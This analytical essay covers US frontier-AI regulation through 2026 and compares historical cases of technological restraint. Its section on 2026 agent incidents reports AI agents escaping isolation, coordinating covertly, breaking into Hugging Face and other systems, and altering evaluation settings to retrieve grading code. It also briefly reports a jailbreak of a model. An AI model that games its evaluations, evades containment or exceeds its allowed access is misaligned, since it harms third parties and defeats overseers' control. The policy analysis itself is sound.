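No American law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing dangerous models, but the governor vetoed it, and later state laws mostly require disclosure. In June 2026 the federal government announced a voluntary review of the most capable models, known as frontier models, and ten days later it issued an order that took one of them off the market.

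### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. This was ten times the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had duties at two stages:

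1. Before training a model, they had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut down every copy they controlled, and write a safety plan.
2. Before releasing it, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, they had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent this. They could not go ahead if an unreasonable risk remained.

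The bill combined testing duties with liability but fell well short of licensing, since no official would have had to approve a model. Developers would have judged the risk themselves. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general could have sued if a violation did serious harm or posed an imminent threat.

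Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He feared the bill would hinder innovation and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

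Newsom's complaint about small models is a reason to widen the bill, and his complaint about basic functions is a reason to narrow it. Later developments support the first, since developers have learned to build more capable models with the same amount of training computation. The second is less convincing for the dangers Wiener had in mind, because a model that can plan a cyberattack can do so whatever purpose its developer sells it for. The demand for evidence was the hardest to answer, because the bill's supporters wanted to act before AI caused a critical harm, and in 2024 nobody could point to one that it had caused.

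### Disclosure laws in three states

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It does not ban the release of dangerous models. New York and Illinois followed. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which California and New York define as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | In force from | Main duties | Deadlines and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
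| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers; report serious incidents | Incident reports within 15 days; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
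| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits | Audits start in 2028 |

None of these laws lets an official stop a release because a model is dangerous. California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Illinois is the first state to require audits of these developers, and the audits may reduce this problem by letting outsiders see how a company applies its framework.

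Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state. The federal government has tried to limit that influence. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it judged too burdensome, and his administration considered using federal funds to press states to drop them (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

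### Executive Order 14409

Trump began his second term in January 2025 by revoking a Biden order under which the Commerce Department collected developers' safety test results. His administration became more cautious in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government vet new models as it vets drugs.

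Trump planned to sign a much milder order on 21 May. It would have let companies voluntarily give the government early access to a model for up to 90 days. He cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could harden into licensing and help China catch up. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the cancellation made heavy-handed control more likely, because a government with no settled procedure would have to improvise one in a crisis.

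Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, with the 90 days cut to 30. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

1. The NSA tests how good a model is at cyberattacks, using a classified benchmark. Its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
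2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on counts. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare.

The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This means only that the order creates no new power to license models. Another clause preserves any authority that agencies already had under other laws, which included the Commerce Department's power over exports.

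The order looked weak at first. Most leading developers had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department, examine their models before release, so CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* doubted the order would change much in practice. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) praised the benchmark because whether a model can exploit a software flaw is fairly objective, but objected that a voluntary review cannot bind a reckless developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that dangerous models could also escape review if major developers declined to take part.

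### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending their systems.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Officials had also approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it cut off a telecoms company as soon as officials asked.

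Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe what happened next in *The week that changed AI*. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

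The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. The same restriction on foreign nationals had troubled cryptographers in the 1990s. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign. By 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

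On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the letter lifting the controls said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

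### The disputed evidence

Officials and Anthropic gave very different accounts of what the jailbreak did. According to the administration, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

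Anthropic later acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. But when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, all of them produced the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a similar point.

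Anthropic's account fits the outcome better, although the company had a strong commercial interest in playing down the problem and the public has not seen Amazon's report. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of Mythos 5's capabilities, officials probably would not have let Fable 5 return with a new filter aimed at one technique.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. The NSA had reportedly been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Concern about Chinese access would explain why the government chose a rule about foreigners even though Americans could use the jailbreak too.

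The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic cooperated. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix or withdraw the model. A White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". People close to Anthropic say it received no details and never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release (*They screwed us*, 2026).

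The order's legal basis is doubtful too. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet, and that it might violate the First Amendment. No court ruled on the order before the government lifted it, so the next company to receive a similar order will not know whether it has to obey.

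### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict an AI model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to about 20 companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said the model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. It also said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from those who defend computer systems, among others. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

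The delay lasted only about two weeks and gave officials time to test the model. But neither OpenAI nor the government said what result would have ended or prolonged the restriction.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August and showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. The framework is unclassified, although the benchmark and the threshold for covered models are classified. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

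Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, a developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Several officials share responsibility for the review. They encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

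The framework exempts open-weight models. The government was able to cut off users' access to Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Nobody could do that with a model people had already downloaded, so a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The exemption makes some sense while open models are less capable, but it will make less sense as they reach the level that worried officials in Mythos.

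Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers complained they could not plan for rules they had not read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that asked the White House to publish the framework. Five Democratic senators had already asked for the criteria. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, such as which models it covers, who may read it and whether companies may still share their models with foreign governments.

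### Whether this is licensing

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to his administration, argued that its voluntary programme was really an involuntary licensing system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he said that the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew how to qualify for a release.

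Adam Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation, called the vetting "not voluntary at all" in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*. He feared that an administration could use it to punish companies it disliked. Conner and the progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe the framework as de facto licensing, so people who disagree about how much to regulate AI agree that the vetting is mandatory in practice.

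When a source said that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light, a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, July 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. Officials present the Fable 5 order as an exception that Anthropic brought on itself.

Strictly speaking, Fable 5 needed a licence from 12 June, because the letter required Anthropic to get approval before letting foreigners use it. GPT-5.6 did not need one, since no law required OpenAI to comply with the request. But OpenAI had good reason to agree, because it had just watched the government force a rival's best product off the market at a few hours' notice. The White House's position became harder to maintain in December, when Axios reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

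An ordinary licence comes with a published standard, a decision and usually a right of appeal. Companies in 2026 had none of these, and what they had to do depended partly on how well they got on with officials. This is a serious flaw even if every decision so far was correct, because nobody outside the process can check whether it was.

### Proposals for public criteria and time limits

The Atlantic Council suggests three changes:

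- The government should publish its criteria for restricting a model. They should say which abilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw has to be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal.
- CAISI should evaluate models, and the export-control office should restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI.
- Before suspending a widely used model, the government should have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Congress should receive it within 48 hours, and the order should expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing it.

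Anthropic has proposed a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, which could supply part of the public criteria. It would score how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. If eight other models really could do what Fable 5 did, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure.

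Published criteria and written findings would have helped in June by letting Anthropic contest the evidence. The expiry date would have made no difference, since the government lifted the order after 18 days. It would matter more in a longer dispute, where officials could otherwise keep an order in place to gain leverage.

Requiring broad harm to be under way before the government can use its emergency power goes too far, because the power then cannot prevent that harm. A model able to help with a devastating cyberattack might do all its damage before officials completed the required paperwork. A better standard would be a written finding, with evidence, that serious harm is likely. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it acts under a law with a fair and transparent process.

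The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with the government if doing so can lead to a shutdown. The Fable 5 order began when a company reported a flaw in a product it had invested in, so the next company to find such a flaw may hesitate to report it.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The events of the summer of 2026 made it harder for opponents of early restrictions to argue, as they had for years, that the gravest dangers of AI were speculative.

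In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

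Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by one of its models, and other cases came out later. In June, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In September, an internal OpenAI model used a network error to reach the internet, and the company paused some training while it improved its safeguards (Lorica, 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

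After these incidents, the risk that AI agents might attack outside computers without being told to was no longer speculative, because it had happened at two leading companies. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, because the known damage was small and some of the agents were taking part in hacking tests, where breaking into systems was close to what their developers had asked for. But a company that cannot contain an agent during a test may have even more trouble containing a more capable one.

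The incidents also changed the argument about when to intervene. Both the Fable 5 order and the voluntary framework deal with who may use a finished model. In the Hugging Face incident, the danger came from a company's own tests, so a review in the last 30 days before release could easily have come too late. Officials met the companies to discuss the framework shortly after the first disclosures but still encouraged them to submit nearly finished models.

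State law has a similar gap. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report losing control of a model if someone is killed or injured. It also requires a report if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that physically harms nobody may fall outside both rules. SB 1047 would probably have covered such a break-in, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

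### Calls to pace AI development

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. This request for the means to slow down is more limited than a call for an immediate halt.

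Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the Fable 5 order. In September he called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November he set out a detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The plan would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

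The waiting period applies to use inside a company, which release rules don't cover. If outside evaluators spend 60 days testing the new model, they may find a fault before it carries over to the model's successor. If they have no access or too few staff, they learn very little from the two-month delay.

Programmers at AI companies already use AI agents for much of their work, and Lorica asks whether an agent that improves part of a training system, or runs experiments and picks the best results, would count as AI building its successor. A narrow definition would be easy to avoid, but a broad one could stop ordinary programming. He considers short delays for safety tests a reasonable compromise, though he is generally cautious about new regulation. He is less convinced by proposals to require companies to offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research,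 because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a company's research tools.

Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. He had accused Anthropic of the same thing in 2025. The concern is reasonable, since a company worth nearly a trillion dollars can afford evaluators and legal staff that a start-up cannot, and the heads of Anthropic's largest rivals had backed the earlier call. But the waiting period would mostly slow the leading company and give others time to catch up. Whether the plan's other duties would protect the leaders depends on how small a developer they cover. Sacks's objection also applies to the administration's own framework, which the largest companies have read but most of their competitors haven't.

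### The federal bills

Only Congress can settle most of these questions, because an administration can change or ignore its own framework at any time. By 4 December 2026, its members had made three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

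| Proposal | Sponsor and status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan; revised, not law | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff; not law | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer; not law | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

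The MONITOR Act would openly create the licensing system that critics say already exists. This would be an improvement if it included public criteria and a right of appeal, though approval before release would not by itself prevent a break-in during testing. The SAFE AI Act fits the events of 2026 best. Its evaluators could watch a company's tests as they happened, and its liability rule would protect third parties like Hugging Face. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas Mythos went from a restricted preview to a public version in about two months.

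None of the three would override stronger state laws, an issue that divides the industry. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state laws eventually, while Anthropic opposes this unless federal rules are at least as strong. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

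## What made restraint hold or fail

The limits in the seven cases lasted from less than three weeks to several decades, and one case had hardly any limits. The table compares the features most likely to explain the difference. "Held" means that officials kept a restriction in force and most of the people it covered obeyed, whether or not the restriction was wise.

| Case | How general | Who could build it | Input officials could control | Could people undo its use? | Did the restriction allow learning? | Exit rule | What happened |
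|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | One technique in biology | A small number of laboratories | Research grants | Yes in a laboratory, perhaps not after a release | Yes, behind containment | Yes, regular review | Held, then officials relaxed it |
| Encryption, US | All digital communication | Any skilled programmer | None | No, people kept copies | Very little | None | Delayed strong products; mostly gone by 2000 |
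| GM crops, EU | One industry | Mostly a few seed companies | Seed sales and farmland | Mostly, though pollen and seeds spread | Partly, through field trials | For the halt only, and unrelated to safety | Held on farms, much less in animal feed |
| Internet and social media, mainly US | Almost everything | Thousands of firms, later a few giant platforms | None at first | Software yes, habits hardly | Few early limits, but companies kept the data | None | Late limits that many users evade |
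| AI, EU | Almost everything | A handful of companies at the frontier | Chips and data centres | Hosted models yes, published weights no | Yes, through tests and reports | None in the AI Act | Duties in force; no model withdrawn under the Act |
| AI, China | Almost everything | As above | As above, plus access to the Chinese market | As above | Yes, research is exempt | None | Held for well-known chatbots; many small products skip approval |
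| AI, US | Almost everything | As above | As above | As above | Partly, but officials kept their criteria secret | None published | One model offline for 19 days, then a review that is voluntary on paper |

Three of the seven cases concern the same technology and are still unfolding, so the table supports only loose patterns.

Restrictions held best where officials controlled something that builders or sellers needed. American biologists needed federal grants, and seed companies needed permission to sell in Europe. Encryption was harder to restrict because it needed only a computer and some published mathematics. Social media fits this pattern worst. By the 2020s a few giant platforms dominated it and any large government could fine them, but control over the companies did not bring control over their users. Most Australian children who used social media before the age limit still used it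 afterwards.

The strict limits that lasted for years were on the narrowest technologies, recombinant DNA and GM crops. China's approval requirement for public chatbots, in place since 2023, fits this pattern worst. But it exempts research and internal business use, so it is much narrower than the technology.

Officials relaxed restrictions in response to new evidence mainly where someone had a duty to act on it. The NIH committee had to review its rules and soon dropped most of them. Europeans learned a great deal about GM crops from field trials and foreign harvests, but no rule required anyone to respond, and most of the limits remain. Encryption fits this pattern least well, since the US government had no rule for ending its controls but still gave up most of them once companies complained of lost sales. Treaties often lack such a rule too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier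 AI* (2026) examined arms and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Their exit terms mainly cover countries that want to leave before the goal is met.

### Technologies that people delayed or abandoned

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many more cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). For example, states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The motives varied widely.

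The United States turned down a range of exotic nuclear weapons and space-based missile defences because of the risks and its treaty commitments, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Danger and cost both counted against nuclear-powered aircraft. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles. DARPA, the US military's research agency, stopped believing in its ten-year programme to build "machines that think", cancelled it in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them.

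A government can reproduce only some of these motives. It can publicise a danger or sign a treaty, but it cannot count on quarrels among a rival's officials.

Maas thinks the record of restraint is better than national self-interest would predict, but he does not expect restraint to come easily with AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI already earns money at every stage, and many companies build it. Public dislike may have grown since he wrote. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all intellectual work) until it is demonstrably safe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence,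 ran the poll, but a Reuters/Ipsos survey supported the result.

### Geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials

Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in more depth for *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series on technologies that people held back despite strong reasons to pursue them. The series is from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

| Technology | What held it back | Estimated value forgone | What the likeliest users could have gained |
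|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering: putting particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight | Disapproval among climate scientists, and campaigns against experiments | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Safety rules that made new plants very expensive | $16 billion a year and about 20,000 lives a year, if it replaced coal | Part of the $16 billion; the health benefits would go to the public |
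| Challenge trials of Covid-19 vaccines: infecting vaccinated volunteers on purpose to get results sooner | Ethics review boards | $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives in the United States, for a two-month gain | Perhaps billions of dollars for a vaccine maker |

These are rough estimates, and some depend on generous assumptions. The nuclear figures assume that reactors replace coal. AI Impacts estimates that if they replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to nothing and they would save about 2,000 lives a year. The vaccine figures assume that researchers could have finished preparing a challenge trial by July 2020. AI Impacts estimates that preparation would take at least eight months, and scientists had published the virus's genome only that January. A second method, which compares deaths before and after vaccines became common, gives about 20,000 American lives.

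The geoengineering case shows how a restriction can prevent the research that might end it. Until 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. But opponents blocked both outdoor experiments that researchers attempted between 2010 and early 2023. One of their main arguments is that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, which would require experiments.

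Review boards have a similar bias towards refusal, because people blame them for approving a study that goes wrong but seldom credit them for approving one that saves lives.

According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. The temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. A power company earns nothing from the cleaner air its reactors provide, and a vaccine maker with more orders than it could fill might have gained little by starting two months earlier. AI companies can charge customers for much of the value they create, so they have more reason to resist a restriction.

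### The selection problem

Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds. People remember the atomic bomb more readily than weapons that nobody built, so lists of restraint probably miss some cases. They may also wrongly count abandoned technologies that were never worth having. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people don't build most of the machines they could because those machines are useless.

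AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* counts a technology as a resisted temptation only if someone had an incentive to pursue it and held back out of concern for harm that would fall mainly on others or much later. Applying this test requires knowing how large the incentive was. If a drug company would have earned nothing extra from a faster trial, lack of interest partly explains why it waited.

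Maas and AI Impacts start from cases where restraint seems to have occurred. Their evidence refutes the claim that restraint never works, but it cannot show how likely the next attempt is to succeed. A better test would start from a list of technologies that powerful people wanted, drawn up at the time, and count how many they got.

### The argument that someone else will build it

Three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, argue that restraint is futile. The argument of Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, runs roughly as follows:

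1. Inventions appear soon after the necessary knowledge and tools exist, and often several people make them independently. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.
2. If one inventor or country holds back, another will therefore go ahead.
3. Governments can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, or one that pays off slowly, such as human cloning. They cannot hold back one that brings quick and overwhelming advantages, such as nuclear weapons.
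4. AI that can replace human workers brings such advantages, so restraint can delay it but not prevent it.

The first premise has its own selection problem, because its examples are all inventions that somebody made. Other inventions came long after they were possible. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould kills bacteria, but according to Grace nobody made a serious attempt to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial disease killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Weavers had worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.

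Nuclear weapons are also an awkward example for the third premise because states abandoned many programmes. Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that the most powerful states kept theirs, and that many of the others relied on a powerful ally for protection. This matters for AI because the United States and China lead the field.

Even if Barnett and colleagues' conclusion is right, an early restriction can still succeed, because its purpose is often to delay a technology while people learn or build defences. They say that American encryption controls collapsed within five years, but the government did not lift most of its export limits until January 2000, more than two decades after it first tried to slow the spread of cryptography. Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, that people may also be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. A delay that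 lets defences against cyberattacks arrive before better tools for attack is very valuable, even if both eventually arrive.

### Whether rivals would go ahead

The second premise requires a rival that is able and willing to continue. Few rivals are able to continue at the frontier. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that a few firms in a few countries control the computing power, cloud services and model development that matter most. But this concentration does not guarantee restraint when the firms belong to rival countries.

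Willingness depends on how much each country fears an accident. Grace illustrates this with a simple game between two countries. Building advanced AI costs 1. A country that builds alone and survives takes 10 from the other. If either builds, there is some chance of a catastrophe that costs both of them 10. With a 50% chance of catastrophe, a country's average result is:

| | The other country builds | The other country holds back |
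|---|---|---|
| It builds | −6 | −1 |
| It holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each country does best by copying the other, so both racing and both holding back are stable. With the same costs but a chance of catastrophe below 45%, a country should build whatever the other does, and above 90% it should never build. If catastrophe costs 100 instead of 10, the lower figure drops to about 8%, but the upper one stays at 90% because the model assumes that a second builder adds no danger. A worse catastrophe therefore makes a mutual halt much easier to keep, but gives a country no extra reason to stop while the other builds. Grace made up the numbers to show that the answer depends on them.

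Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that countries would race for superintelligence because they think it could defeat a superpower's military. Losing control of a technology that powerful would also threaten the country that built it. They conclude that informed governments should prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to race.

Roussel and colleagues present a less reassuring model, in which racing carries an assumed 15% chance of catastrophe. Halting serves each country's own interest if both consider catastrophe bad enough. But when the two are almost level and fear coming second more than catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. If only the leader is worried enough about catastrophe, it stops and the other country carries on. A small gap between American and Chinese models therefore makes restraint harder, although it also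 means neither side can be confident of winning.

There is also disagreement about whether the two countries are racing. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that they were not, since governments invested relatively little in the most advanced AI and many leading models were open-weight. They added that a rival might not race, and that a country that starts racing may provoke the other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still thought in October 2026, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. The evidence is mixed. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, and Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, though this is a company's plan and not a government's. Dung also worked with Roussel, so these papers are not independent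 support for restraint.

### How long inspectors could keep an agreement alive

Even if two countries would both prefer to stop, each needs to know that the other has stopped. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites inspections for nuclear and chemical weapons as the best precedents. Trust may not be enough, since the Soviet Union secretly breached the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. AI is harder to inspect in one respect because, as AI Impacts notes, a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine.

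*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models another difficulty. Suppose two countries freeze their AI at its current level when one is six months behind the other.

1. If the country behind secretly continues, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its original lag because it had been learning from the leader, and the closer it gets, the less remains to copy.
2. Both countries keep acquiring chips during the freeze, so cheating becomes faster. After two years a secret programme would need only 5.7 months to catch up.
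3. Each country therefore has less time to respond and must pay for closer inspection. Once the response time falls below 6.9 months, deterring a cheat costs more than the agreement is worth.

In this example the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Doubling the cost of inspection makes it unworkable from the start. Halving the cost extends it to almost 32 months, still well short of the five-year pause proposed in Plan A by the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario.

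Gan assumes the values behind these figures, so the exact number of months means little. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that an agreement would hold longer if it also limited the growth of computing power. The model also weakens the claim that a leader's restraint is pointless. If rivals learn much of what they know from the leader, they also slow down when it stops.

### Chips and data centres

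Training a frontier model in late 2026 still takes vast numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. The chips are easier to find than software, and a government can block their sale. The American record suggests that controls on chips are also easier to maintain than controls on models. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of chips and some model weights. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but according to Chesterman it kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips.

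Chip controls have not kept China far behind in AI. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese companies went from trailing by as much as five years to trailing by a few months. They were short of the best chips and concentrated on open models built with "good enough" technology. This does not prove the controls failed, since nobody knows what these companies would have built with all the chips they wanted.

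Better training methods also weaken chip controls, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would therefore restrict research into both these methods and better chips, much as American law restricts information about nuclear weapons. That would close a gap, but it would require controlling the spread of ideas, which the US government could not do for long with cryptography.

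### Open-weight models

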